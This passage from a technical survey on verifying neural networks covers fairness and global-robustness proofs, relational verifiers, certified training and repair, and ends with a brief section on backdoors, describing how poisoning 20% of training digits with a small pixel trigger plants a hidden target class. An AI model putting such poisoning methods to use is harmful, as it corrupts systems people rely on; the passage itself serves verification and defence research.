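The credit network's score, s = ReLU(2x + 0.2a) − 1, is 2x − 1 for a = 0 and 2x − 0.8 for a = 1. The verifier has to check two cases. In the first, the network rejects the applicant with a = 0 and accepts the one with a = 1. This happens at x = 0.45, which is enough to refute fairness. The opposite case is impossible because it would need 2x − 1 ≥ 0 and 2x − 0.8 < 0.

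If the protected feature has more than two values, the verifier only needs to compare the first value with each of the others. If the classes match in every comparison, they must also match between any two of the other values.

Duplicating the network doubles the number of neurons and squares the number of possible combinations of ReLU states, so exact solving takes much more computation. With 50 unstable ReLUs in each copy, the number of combinations rises from about 10¹⁵ to about 10³⁰. The inputs also range over a large domain, so fewer ReLUs have a fixed state. Fukuda and colleagues measured a similar effect on two copies of a digit classifier with 2,068 ReLUs in total. An average of 17 ReLUs were unstable when an eighth of the input features could vary, and 406 when all of them could.

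### Expressing the comparison as a single network

In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) convert the whole comparison into a form that existing verifiers accept by adding two small networks. The first, a generator, takes a point w from a box, in which every coordinate has its own fixed range, and produces the inputs to compare. Each input goes to its own copy of the original network. The second, a checker, takes the inputs and the resulting scores and returns a number that is at least 0 exactly when they satisfy the specification. Boetius and Leue prove that the original network satisfies the global specification if and only if the combined network's output is at least 0 for every w in the box.

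Boetius and Leue construct the auxiliary networks by hand from affine maps and ReLUs instead of training them, so the networks compute the intended conditions exactly. For example, a network can compute max(p, q) as ReLU(p − q) + q.

For the credit network, the generator turns x into the pair (x, 0) and (x, 1). If s₀ and s₁ are the two scores, the checker can compute

max(min(s₀, s₁), min(−s₀, −s₁)),

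which is at least 0 when the scores have the same sign. (A score of exactly 0 counts as either class.) At x = 0.6 the scores are 0.2 and 0.4, and the checker returns 0.2. At x = 0.45 they are −0.1 and 0.1, and it returns −0.1. The single number 0.45 is now a counterexample for the combined network, and the generator turns it back into a pair of applicants.

Other global specifications need only a different generator and checker. For global robustness, the generator takes an input and a small shift, adds them and clips the result to the domain. For a protected feature with many values, the generator produces one input for each value, and the combined network contains a copy of the original network for each input. Boetius and Leue also cover monotonicity, which requires an output to move in only one direction as a given input rises.

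Their paper contains no experiments. They report that researchers who tried to verify global robustness in 2017 found it infeasible with the tools of the time, and that specialised methods later made it possible. They acknowledge that their formulation does not remove the need for such methods. A general verifier can read the combined network, but it may bound the copies so loosely that it proves nothing.

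### Why separate bounds are too loose

Suppose a verifier applies interval arithmetic to each copy of the credit network separately, with x anywhere in [0, 1]. The score lies in [−1, 1] for the first copy, where a = 0, and in [−0.8, 1.2] for the second, where a = 1. These ranges allow the scores to differ by as much as 1.2 − (−1) = 2.2. A difference that large would require x = 0 in the first copy and x = 1 in the second, but both copies have the same x.

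The two scores actually differ by 0.2 for every x, and the verifier can find this by subtracting before it computes bounds. The two ReLU inputs differ by (2x + 0.2) − 2x = 0.2. Neither input is ever negative, so both ReLUs pass their input through unchanged, and subtracting the scores cancels the constant −1.

The network is unfair, but a difference of 0.2 between the scores limits the inputs on which it can be unfair. The classes can differ only when the score for a = 0 lies between −0.2 and 0, which means x is in [0.4, 0.5). A bound of 2.2 doesn't rule out unfairness for any x.

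Splitting the input range into smaller pieces doesn't always solve the problem. For example, the credit network that ignores a and has the score 2x − 1 in both copies is fair. But on any piece with 0.5 in its interior, each copy can produce either class, so separate intervals can't prove fairness there, however small the piece is. Tracking the difference between the two scores proves fairness immediately, because that difference is 0.

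Linear bounds are better because they are functions of the shared x, but they also lose information at unstable ReLUs. Suppose the same ReLU receives the same value z in [−1, 1] in both copies. The sloping upper bound on its output is (z + 1)/2. At z = 0, the relaxation therefore allows each copy's output to be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the two outputs can differ by as much as 0.5, although both are actually 0. In a deep network, such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

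### How RaVeN tracks differences

RaVeN, a verifier that Banerjee, Xu and Singh published in 2024, computes bounds on each copy and on the difference between the copies. Fukuda and colleagues, who describe its method, call the difference between two corresponding neurons a relational neuron. RaVeN propagates bounds on Δz, the difference between the two inputs of a ReLU, and Δy, the difference between its two outputs.

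1. At the input, the specification gives the bounds. For global robustness, each difference lies in [−ε, ε]. For fairness, it would be 0 for every unprotected feature and 1 or −1 for a binary protected one.
2. An affine map multiplies the differences by its weights, Δz = W Δy, where Δy comes from the previous layer. The constants b cancel.
3. A ReLU never decreases and never rises faster than its input. If Δz is positive, Δy therefore lies between 0 and Δz, and if Δz is negative, Δy lies between Δz and 0.
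4. At the output, the result is a range for the difference between the two scores.

In step 3, Δz often has a range [l, u] that includes both negative and positive values. RaVeN then encloses both cases between two straight lines, a relaxation that Wang, Huang and Zhu had used in 2022:

l(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δy ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l).

RaVeN tightens this where possible using the bounds on each copy. For instance, if the neuron is inactive in both copies, Δy = 0 whatever Δz is.

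If Δz lies in [−0.1, 0.1], the relaxation still allows Δy to be anything from −0.05 to 0.05 at Δz = 0, although equal inputs always give equal outputs. This error is far smaller than the 0.5 that separate relaxations allowed in the earlier example, but it can still cause false alarms.

### SABRE: splitting on the difference

SABRE, which Fukuda and colleagues introduced in August 2026, reduces these false alarms by branch and bound. It splits on the sign of Δz, which shows which copy gives the neuron the larger input, whereas ordinary branch and bound splits on whether one neuron is active. In the branch with Δz ≥ 0, the bounds become 0 ≤ Δy ≤ Δz, which removes the slack at Δz = 0. In a small example, splitting on whether a neuron was active gave an output difference in the range [−0.15, 0.15], while splitting on the sign of Δz gave [−0.067, 0.15].

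For each piece, SABRE solves linear programs that contain both copies, the constraints on the differences and all the splits made so far. It checks each suspected pair of inputs on the real network and splits again after a false alarm. To choose the next neuron to split, SABRE uses the dual of the linear program, an equivalent formulation in which the bound is a sum of terms for individual neurons. From these terms it can estimate, with little computation, how much each possible split would help.

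The property that Fukuda and colleagues verify limits the change in one output score s:

for all x, x′ in Ω: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε implies |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ δ,

where Ω is a box of inputs. A useful network can satisfy this version of global robustness, because it limits the score and does not compare classes.

SABRE was tested on 817 problems against four baselines. The first was RaVeN alone. SABRE and the other three baselines use branch and bound and all start with RaVeN, so the table counts only the additional problems each one solved. Two of these baselines split on individual neurons. One chooses them as verifiers of a single run usually do, much like RABBit, an earlier tool for perturbations that must work on many inputs at once. The other chooses them using SABRE's dual formulation. The last baseline splits on relational neurons chosen at random.

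| Benchmark | Problems | RaVeN alone | SABRE | Individual neurons (usual / dual choice) | Random relational neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 / 9 | 44 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23 / 27 | 44 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6 / 8 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28 / 31 | 8 |
| German traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 / 23 | 9 |
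| Total | 817 | 115 | 204 | 93 / 98 | 116 |

SABRE solved about twice as many additional problems as either method that splits on individual neurons. The choice of neuron also matters. Even random relational splits did far better than carefully chosen splits on individual neurons on the aircraft networks, but they did far worse on the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks.

CIFAR-10 is the only benchmark where SABRE lost to individual splitting. At the smallest distance between inputs, 1/256, SABRE solved 5 additional problems and the individual methods solved 16 each. At 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and the others solved 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues attribute the loss to the large number of unstable ReLUs in the CIFAR-10 network, where each relational split gains only a little when the differences are small.

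Even with SABRE, 498 of the 817 problems remained unsolved. The networks had at most 9,518 neurons, and the time limits ranged from seven minutes to two hours per problem. For images, the properties were "global" only within Ω, a box around one image with a radius of 2/256 to 12/256. Only the aircraft problems covered realistic operating ranges.

SABRE is incomplete, meaning it may split on every relational neuron without reaching an answer. This is because after a split at Δz = 0, the neuron's output difference can still lie anywhere between 0 and Δz, depending on whether the neuron is active in each copy.

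Fukuda and colleagues tested only global robustness, where every input can change by a small amount. In a fairness check, one input changes by a large step and the others stay equal. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that relational splitting works better when the differences are larger, but this may not hold for fairness checks.

### Exempting decisions the network is unsure about

Athavale and colleagues keep the comparison of classes and deal with the decision boundary by adding a condition on confidence. Networks often convert their scores z₁ to zₙ into probabilities by the softmax function,

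softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)),

and the confidence conf(f(x)) is the highest of these probabilities. A network is globally 2-safe for a confidence threshold κ and tolerances ε if

for all x, x′: cond(x, x′, ε) and conf(f(x)) > κ imply class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

In this formula, x is the complete input, including the protected features. For robustness, cond requires every feature to differ by no more than its tolerance. For fairness, it requires the protected features to differ and the others to stay within their tolerances. A pair of inputs is exempt only if the network's confidence is low for both.

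The exemption changes the result for the credit network. Suppose the network's score s competes with a fixed score of 0 for rejection, so that the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−|s|)). For the applicants the network treats unfairly, s is always within 0.2 of zero, so the confidence never exceeds 0.55. The network therefore violates basic individual fairness but, with zero tolerance for x, satisfies the confidence-based version for κ = 0.55.

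Some exemption is unavoidable for global robustness but not for basic fairness, because a network can treat applicants near the boundary alike whatever their protected feature. These are the applicants for whom a small advantage is most likely to change the decision. The threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the scores of the credit network by 10 leaves every decision the same but raises the confidence in the unfair cases to as much as 0.88. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge a related problem: a network that is never confident satisfies the property trivially.

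**Approximating softmax.** Softmax contains exponentials, which many verifiers cannot handle. Athavale and colleagues first rewrite it with the sigmoid function Sig(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)):

softmax(z)ᵢ = Sig(zᵢ − L), where L = log Σ_{j≠i} exp(zⱼ).

If M is the largest of the other scores, L lies between M and M + log(n − 1). This gives the bounds

Sig(zᵢ − M − log(n − 1)) ≤ softmax(z)ᵢ ≤ Sig(zᵢ − M).

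They then replace the sigmoid by straight segments that stay within a chosen error δ of it. An error of 0.005 takes 35 segments. In total, the approximate confidence may be too low by at most

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ.

The first term is zero with two classes, about 0.17 with three, and 0.5 with ten. To certify a threshold κ, the verifier has to prove the property on the approximate network for a threshold lower by this amount. The soundness proof also assumes an approximate confidence above 0.5, so no threshold is usable with ten classes. Athavale and colleagues limit their method to networks with two to five outputs.

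They used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex that accepts ReLUs, maxima and linear constraints, and gave it two copies of the network with the approximate softmax on top. Marabou has no operation for requiring the two predicted classes to differ, so they ran a separate query for each class i to check whether the first copy can predict i while the second predicts another class.

They trained networks with up to 50 neurons on four datasets about people. On German Credit, they found counterexamples to global robustness for thresholds below 0.7 and proved global robustness for thresholds above 0.75. On the other three datasets, they proved it for all thresholds above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less.

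The quick proofs are less impressive than they look. Two of the three networks, for the Adult income data and for law school results, have two classes, so their confidence exceeds 0.5 for every input except an exact tie. When κ is near 0.5, almost nothing is exempt, and the property is close to plain global robustness, which a classifier can satisfy only by ignoring its continuous features. These two networks probably give most people the same answer. The Adult network is 77% accurate, but always predicting the lower income would be right almost as often, because about three quarters of the people in that dataset earn no more than $50,000.

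The fairness results are more varied.

| Dataset | Protected feature | Threshold κ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | proved | 10 s |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | proved | 11 s |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | refuted | 7 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | refuted | 18 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | refuted | 26 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 2 h 51 min |

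The network was trained on data about the use of COMPAS, a commercial tool with which American judges and parole officers estimate the risk of reoffending. For gender, Athavale and colleagues found counterexamples at every threshold they tried. For ethnicity, the softmax approximation matters because the network has three outputs. When they ran the real network on the counterexample for the 0.99 threshold, its confidence was only 0.969. They conclude that the network is fair above 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, with the range between undecided. In practice, a network that changes its answer with ethnicity at a confidence of 0.969 is hardly fair. The proof at 0.999 took nearly three hours for a network with at most 50 neurons.

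### Writing a two-run property in a standard format

General verifiers read specifications in a common language, VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 could refer to only one network with one input and one output. Cordeiro and colleagues noted in January 2025 that it could not express hyperproperties, which relate several runs, without special tooling. Users worked around this by merging two copies of the network into one file, as in Boetius and Leue's construction. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists two drawbacks of merging: the solver cannot share bounds between the copies, and the merged file is not the one that runs in practice.

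Version 2.0 lets users declare a second copy directly. Leaving out the line with the version number, a fairness check for the credit network looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output S real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input Y real [2])
  (declare-output T real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (== X[0] Y[0]))
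(assert (== X[1] 0.0))
(assert (== Y[1] 1.0))
(assert (or (and (>= S[0] 0.0) (< T[0] 0.0))
            (and (< S[0] 0.0) (>= T[0] 0.0))))
```

The line "equal-to f" means that both declarations refer to the same network file. The assertions restrict the credit record to [0, 1], make it the same in both copies, set the protected feature to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other, and require different decisions. Like every VNN-LIB query, this one describes a counterexample, so the network is fair if the solver finds that no pair of inputs satisfies it. Here X = (0.45, 0) and Y = (0.45, 1) would satisfy it. According to Roy and colleagues, declaring the two networks equal lets a solver reuse its deductions and work much more efficiently.

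The annual competition has only begun to use this. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers an edition with 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, held before version 2.0 existed. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 all 24 benchmarks in the main track came in both versions. Four more came only in version 2.0, all in the extended track, which holds benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include in the main one. One of these four, with 50 problems, concerns monotonicity of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, a property of two runs. Six of the 13 tools entered it, including PyRAT, which represents sets of values in a way that preserves relations between copies of a network. None of the competition's 30 benchmarks concerns fairness.

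## Fairness verification, certified training and repair: what the experiments show

Fairness has no shared benchmark, so research groups test their tools on networks of their own choice, though mostly on the same four datasets. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult), whether a borrower is a good risk (German Credit), whether a customer will take out a term deposit (Bank Marketing) or whether a defendant will reoffend (COMPAS). Most of the networks have at most 300 hidden neurons, which makes them far smaller than the image classifiers in the competition. The problem is hard because a proof has to cover the whole input domain. For German Credit, Kim and colleagues put the number of possible applicants at more than 435 trillion.

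### The first tools mostly found violations

Urban and colleagues published Libra in 2020. It checks whether a network's predicted class ever depends on a protected feature, which is equivalent to checking individual fairness over a domain. Libra divides the domain into regions and analyses the network on each one, forwards and backwards, with over-approximations similar to those in bound propagation. It can prove that a region is fair, but as Biswas and Rajan point out, it cannot produce a counterexample when a region is unfair. Kim and colleagues report that it took several hours on a network with only 20 hidden neurons, even using several processors.

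Biswas and Rajan wanted counterexamples, so they built Fairify (2022) on an SMT solver. They collected 25 networks, many of them published by data scientists on Kaggle, with 9 to 300 hidden neurons each, for the Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing datasets. When they gave the solver two complete copies of each network, it settled only one of the 25 within 30 hours. Dividing the input domain into regions didn't help by itself, because the networks were still too complex, so Fairify also shrinks the network separately for each region.

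1. It cuts the range of each feature into pieces of a chosen maximum size. Every combination of pieces is a region, which gave 201 regions for German Credit, 510 for Bank Marketing and 16,000 for Adult.
2. Within a region, it bounds each neuron by interval arithmetic and removes those that can never be active. If the bounds leave a neuron open, it asks the solver about that neuron alone.
3. It gives the solver two copies of the smaller network and up to 100 seconds.
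4. If that fails, it also removes neurons that stayed inactive in 1,000 random runs and look unimportant, and tries for another 100 seconds.

The neurons removed in step 4 might be active for some rare input, so a proof obtained after this step holds only for the smaller network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the smaller network instead of the original, and they measured no loss of accuracy. But each region has its own smaller network, so the deployed system would be a collection of them.

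Fairify settled 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes each and found all 19 unfair. With an hour per network and smaller regions, it settled three more, also unfair. It proved none of these networks fair over its whole domain, although Biswas and Rajan describe them as "verified".

In one of Fairify's odder counterexamples, two 89-year-olds who both work 59 hours a week differ only in race and get different predictions. Fairify takes the smallest and largest value of each feature from the training data and allows every combination in between. The domain therefore includes many people who are unlikely to exist, and a network can fail verification because of them alone.

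### Local and global fairness on the same data

Khedr and Shoukry built CertiFair (2022), which gives a product network to PeregriNN, a sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks. In their property, two people count as similar if no feature differs by more than a tolerance δ, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. On the Adult dataset, they compared a local check, which looks for counterexamples only around people in the training data, with a global check, which lets both people vary over the whole domain.

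| Check | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.03 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.07 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locally fair | 89.25% | 100% | 81.42% | 100% | 99.95% |
| Globally fair | 6.56% | 65.98% | 6.40% | 57.39% | 66.35% |

At δ = 0.03, the verifier found no counterexample near anyone in the data, yet it could not certify a third of the domain. This supports Khedr and Shoukry's main point that checks around known people can miss violations elsewhere. The size of the gap is less informative, because the two rows measure different things. For the global figure, they divide the domain into partitions, one for each combination of values of categorical features such as occupation and marital status. A single counterexample disqualifies a whole partition, however many people in it the network treats fairly.

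The columns are also hard to compare with each other. A larger tolerance δ makes more pairs count as similar, so for one fixed network and a complete verifier, neither percentage could rise as δ grows. Here the percentages go up and down, which suggests that the columns describe different networks.

The tolerances cause a more serious problem. Age and working hours can still take any value inside a partition, and the class must stay the same across every small step, so a partition passes only if the network assigns everyone in it the same class. The 6.40% is low mostly because age and working hours affect the network's decisions in most partitions, which need not involve discrimination by race or sex.

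### Measuring how much of the domain is fair

A single counterexample makes a network unfair, so a yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a network that is unfair to a handful of possible applicants from one that is unfair to half of them. *DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore computes a fairness score, which is the share of inputs for which changing the protected features cannot change the class. The tool gives a network and its copy to an existing verifier. If the verifier proves a region fair, the region counts towards the score. Otherwise, DeepGemini splits the region in half and tries again.

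DeepGemini's score only rises, so users can stop the tool at any time and still have a valid lower bound. Xie and colleagues tried several ways of choosing which feature to split, from random selection to taking the one with the most influence on an important hidden neuron. They evaluated DeepGemini on German Credit and COMPAS and found it faster than Libra. According to Kim and colleagues, the networks had up to about 250 hidden neurons.

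FairQuant (2024), by Kim and colleagues, replaces the general verifier with a calculation that takes much less compute. For a protected feature with two values, it works as follows.

1. Bound the network's score over the region twice, once for each value of the protected feature.
2. If both ranges are entirely positive or both entirely negative, everyone in the region gets the same answer as their counterpart, and the region is fair.
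3. If one range is entirely positive and the other entirely negative, everyone in the region gets a different answer from their counterpart, and the region is unfair.
4. Otherwise, split the region in half along the feature with the largest estimated effect on the score, and repeat.

The credit network that uses the protected feature is unfair exactly for x in [0.4, 0.5). A yes-or-no verifier would report only that the network is unfair. Leaving aside the end points, FairQuant's procedure first proves [0.5, 1] fair, then [0, 0.25] and then [0.25, 0.375], which together cover 87.5% of the domain. It then finds [0.4375, 0.5] and [0.40625, 0.4375] unfair, which is another 9.4%. After five rounds of splitting, 3.1% is undecided, and any applicants the network treats unfairly must have records between 0.375 and 0.5. A bank could have staff review applications in that range and use the network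 for the rest.

Kim and colleagues tested FairQuant on the 25 networks from Fairify and on seven new ones for COMPAS. FairQuant found counterexamples for all 32, so a yes-or-no verdict would not have distinguished between them.

| Dataset | Networks | Hidden neurons | Proved fair by Fairify | Proved fair by FairQuant | FairQuant's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 8 | 18–300 | 1–77% | 84–96% | 0.4–71 s |
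| German Credit | 5 | 9–124 | 0–99% | 33–99.8% | 0.3–32 s |
| Adult | 12 | 10–200 | 0–0.6% | 19–91% | 0.9 s–8 min |
| COMPAS | 7 | 24–10,000 | 0–80% | 97–98% | 0.01–101 s |

Fairify usually ran for its full 30 minutes. It was not designed to measure shares of the domain, but the comparison still shows how much faster the interval calculation covers it. Kim and colleagues also tried α,β-CROWN on two merged copies of a network. It found counterexamples within seconds but gave a verdict only for the whole domain.

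The COMPAS row makes FairQuant look more scalable than the evidence supports. For each of the seven networks, the unfair share is exactly the number of counterexamples divided by 625 (17 counterexamples give 2.72%, for example). The domain therefore seems to contain only 625 pairs of people, which could all be checked by running the network 1,250 times. The result for 10,000 neurons shows that FairQuant can process a network of that size, but not that it can cover a large domain with one. The largest network it handled on a large domain had 300 hidden neurons.

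For the other three datasets, FairQuant did not prove any region entirely unfair, so everything it did not prove fair is undecided. The true share of fair inputs can therefore be much higher than the certified share. Regions stay undecided for two reasons. First, FairQuant bounds the two groups separately, so it cannot decide a region that the decision boundary crosses, even if the protected feature has no effect on the network's output. Second, after 15 splits it starts to test random pairs, and if it finds a counterexample, it stops analysing the region and leaves it undecided.

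Later measurements give an idea of how many fair inputs FairQuant left uncertified. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, sampled 100,000 random inputs for several networks from this collection. For what appears to be the same German Credit network, judging by its accuracy, they found unfair treatment by age for 8.77% of the inputs, so about 91% were fair, while FairQuant had certified 33%. For an Adult network tested for gender, 99% of the sampled inputs were fair, and FairQuant had certified 91%.

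The share of possible inputs that a network treats unfairly can also be much higher or lower than the share of actual applicants it treats unfairly. By default, FairQuant weights every combination of features equally, including improbable ones, although Kim and colleagues note that it could use a realistic distribution instead. Ma and colleagues found that a network trained on the Adult dataset treated 3.65% of random inputs unfairly by age, but 21.64% of the people in the dataset. For gender in German Credit, the figures were 7.43% and 2.60%.

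### Training a network to be fair

Since almost every trained network fails the check, some researchers change the training. Khedr and Shoukry add a penalty to the usual training loss. The penalty is a weight λ times an upper bound on how much the network's output can differ between two people. On Adult with zero tolerance, the penalty raised the share of partitions without a counterexample from 1.77% to 97.86% and lowered accuracy from 84.55% to 82.33%. On COMPAS, the share rose from 47.22% to 100% and accuracy fell from 68.30% to 65.08%. These networks had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each.

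The penalty is crude because the bound covers all pairs of people in the domain, however different, so it can reach zero only if the network gives everybody the same output. This is why Khedr and Shoukry still need the verifier after training, and why a large λ reduces accuracy. On German Credit with tolerances, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the fair share from 95.06% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 73.00% to 66.33%. Labelling every borrower in that dataset a good risk would be 70% accurate.

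Another penalty considers only inputs close to those of people in the training data. It was usually less effective, but on a dataset of law students it did better, with 86.45% of the partitions fair compared with 70.10%, and it reduced accuracy less.

With tolerances, the Adult network reached 100%. The argument about small steps implies that this network ignores age and working hours and decides from the categorical features alone, yet it was still 82.34% accurate. The penalty made the network satisfy the definition, but few lenders or employers would want what the definition requires.

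Zhang and Sun (2025) try to make verification after training unnecessary. They start from a provably fair network and train it in a way that is supposed to keep it fair. The starting network's weights are all close to zero, so it gives everyone nearly the same score. Fairify proved all six of their starting networks fair in 2 to 38 minutes each, but could not prove any of its 25 trained networks fair. The proofs were easy because the starting networks have learned nothing. The starting network for Adult was 75.4% accurate, about the same as always predicting the lower income.

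During training, Zhang and Sun randomly replace the protected feature. If it has k possible values, the network receives the true value with probability

e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

and otherwise one of the other values, each with equal probability. For two values and γ = 0, the network sees the result of a coin toss, from which it cannot learn anything about the person. Zhang and Sun choose γ before training so that the updates which could introduce a dependence on the protected feature average out to zero.

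Zhang and Sun's main theorem states that a fair network is "expected to be" fair after one such update. This is weaker than a guarantee because a real update uses a limited number of random replacements and can deviate from the average. The proof also relies on approximations that are accurate only for very small updates. They bound the probability of large deviations, but training consists of thousands of updates. They then state without these qualifications that the final network is guaranteed to be fair, which the theorem does not establish.

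The experiments don't close this gap, because Zhang and Sun report verifier results only for the starting networks. They tested the trained networks by changing the protected feature of each person in the test set. The answer never changed in any of nine combinations of dataset and protected feature. With ordinary training, it stayed the same for only 25.60% of the law students when gender changed. These tests are good evidence that the method works on realistic people, but they don't prove that the trained networks are fair.

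The method lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.66 percentage points compared with ordinary training, although accuracy on COMPAS fell by 4.78 points. Training took only about 2% longer. Zhang and Sun also trained a network with 8.4 million parameters this way, and it was 84.93% accurate on Adult. But if γ is close to zero, the method does almost the same thing as deleting the protected column, and deletion gives an exact guarantee without any theorem about training.

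### Repairing a finished network

Retraining is not always possible, for example if the network comes from another company and the training data are private. Ma and colleagues' tool ProF, from May 2026, changes an existing network and needs only a small sample of training data. It starts with 100 randomly chosen people, called the repair set. For each person xᵢ, the set S(xᵢ) contains everyone who differs from xᵢ only in the protected features. If the user sets a tolerance, it also includes people who differ slightly in another feature. The aim is a network that gives everyone in each S(xᵢ) the same class.

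ProF first changes all layers except the last. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, it computes an interval that contains every value the neuron can take on S(xᵢ). If these intervals are narrow, the last layer receives almost the same inputs for similar people. ProF therefore adjusts the weights by gradient descent to narrow the intervals while keeping the error low on a few hundred training examples.

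This makes unfair answers rarer but does not exclude them. ProF then repairs the last layer, which computes the score W·h + b from the hidden values h. It looks for the smallest changes ΔW and Δb for which a proof exists:

minimise ‖ΔW‖₁ + |Δb| such that, for each i,
(W + ΔW)·h + b + Δb is either ≥ 0 for all h in Hᵢ or < 0 for all h in Hᵢ.

The set Hᵢ is guaranteed to contain all hidden values for people in S(xᵢ). The mixed-integer program uses one binary variable per person to encode whether the class is positive or negative, so it has 100 binary variables regardless of the network's size.

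A linear solver cannot handle the term ΔW·h, because both factors are unknown. Ma and colleagues use duality to remove the product. For a fixed ΔW, the lowest score over Hᵢ is the optimal value of a linear program, and every feasible solution of the dual program gives a lower bound on that score. The dual does not contain h, so the solver only has to find a ΔW and a dual solution that proves the score is never negative, and all of these conditions are linear.

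The choice of Hᵢ affects how much ProF has to change the weights. In the paper's example, the score is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, and intervals allow h₁ and h₂ each to take any value from 0 to 14. The lowest score would be −1.8, and the smallest repair changes the weights by 0.13 in total. But no input produces h₁ = 14 and h₂ = 14 together. Linear bounds, which capture part of the relationship between the two neurons, reduce the necessary change to 0.10, and the exact set would need only 0.075. Smaller changes generally preserve more accuracy, and in the experiments linear bounds produced more accurate networks than intervals.

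Ma and colleagues repaired networks for nine combinations of dataset and protected feature, in an average of 18 seconds each. Their results have very different standing as evidence:

| People or inputs checked | Unfair before | Unfair after | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 people in the repair set | 9.22% | 0% | proof |
| Everyone in the dataset | 10.56% | 0.43% | measurement |
| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 0.33% | measurement |

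The paper's figure of 93.16% for "the entire input space" is the relative drop from 4.79% to 0.33%. It is an estimate from a sample and does not mean that 93.16% of the space is provably fair. The proof covers only the 100 sets S(xᵢ). With no tolerance and gender as the protected feature, each set contains two people, so running the network 200 times would confirm the result. The bounds matter more when tolerances make the sets infinite. ProF also removed all violations from the repair set in that case.

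Random sampling may also miss violations that a directed search would find. Ma and colleagues therefore ran four testing tools that search for unfair pairs. On average, the tools found 84% to 95% fewer pairs after the repair than before. The repair worked least well for race on Adult, where one tool still found 74% as many as before.

The repair lowered accuracy by an average of 2.27 percentage points. With several protected features at once or with tolerances, the drop was 2.90 points. GRFT, the best earlier repair method in the comparison, lowered accuracy by 3.32 points and reduced unfairness on random inputs by 72.67%, without proving fairness. The next table compares the accuracy losses of the three methods that change the network. The comparison is rough because the protected features and original networks differ.

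| Method | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertiFair training, zero tolerance | 84.55% → 82.33% | 75.30% → 72.66% | 68.30% → 65.08% | 93–100% of partitions |
| Zhang and Sun's training | 83.30% → 83.23% | 75.50% → 75.00% | 72.53% → 67.75% | the starting network |
| ProF | 85.24% → 82.50% | 72.67% → 69.67% | 73.85% → 72.47% | 100 people and those similar to them |

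CertiFair, the oldest of the three, gives by far the broadest proof, but only for networks with 40 to 60 hidden neurons. The newer methods are faster or work on already trained networks, but they prove less about the domain as a whole. An obvious next step is to combine them with a verifier such as FairQuant, which could measure how much of the domain is provably fair after Zhang and Sun's training or a repair by ProF.

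### Group fairness and statistical certificates

A verifier needs both the network and a probability distribution over applicants to check group fairness. FairSquare (2017) computes each group's acceptance probability by numerical integration, adding up the probabilities of the regions in which the network accepts. Khedr and Shoukry note that FairSquare does not scale well to neural networks.

In 2024, Boetius and colleagues published a more recent method that uses branch and bound. Suppose the credit network uses the protected feature and records are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1 in both groups. Dividing this range into four equal pieces leaves one piece undecided for each group, so both acceptance rates lie between 50% and 75%. Splitting the undecided pieces twice more narrows the rate to between 50% and 56.25% for a = 0 and between 62.5% and 68.75% for a = 1. The ranges no longer overlap,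 which proves that the network violates demographic parity under this distribution. Better bounds on the network reduce the number of splits needed. Boetius and colleagues report that their method takes tens of seconds on problems that took earlier methods tens of minutes.

Sampling is an alternative for networks that are too large for such bounds. VeriFair (2019) runs the network on random members of the population and uses concentration inequalities, which limit how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Its conclusions therefore hold with high probability, not certainty. For example, if 1,000 independent random tests find no violation, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of cases in the population are violations, regardless of the network's size.

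Chaudhary and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. They take prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, add text drawn at random from a specified distribution, and check whether the model's responses show bias between the groups. The certificate is a range that, with a stated confidence, contains the probability of an unbiased response. It covers only prompts from the chosen distribution, and it depends on how bias is detected. Even if that probability is certified to be very high, the model can still give a biased response to a rare prompt, whereas a proof of individual fairness rules out every exception in its domain.

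## What counts as a backdoor, and what its absence means

The pattern that activates a backdoor is its trigger. In the classic attack, somebody with access to the training data adds the trigger to some of the images and relabels them as a target class. Pham and Sun (2022) did this to 20% of a set of handwritten digits in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, using a white 3-by-3-pixel square as the trigger. If the attack works, the trained network classifies ordinary digits correctly but assigns the target class to nearly every digit with the square.

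Attackers can also tamper with the training code or alter the weights directly, according to *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on defences (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025). Some attacks leave every label correct, which makes the poisoned images harder to spot.

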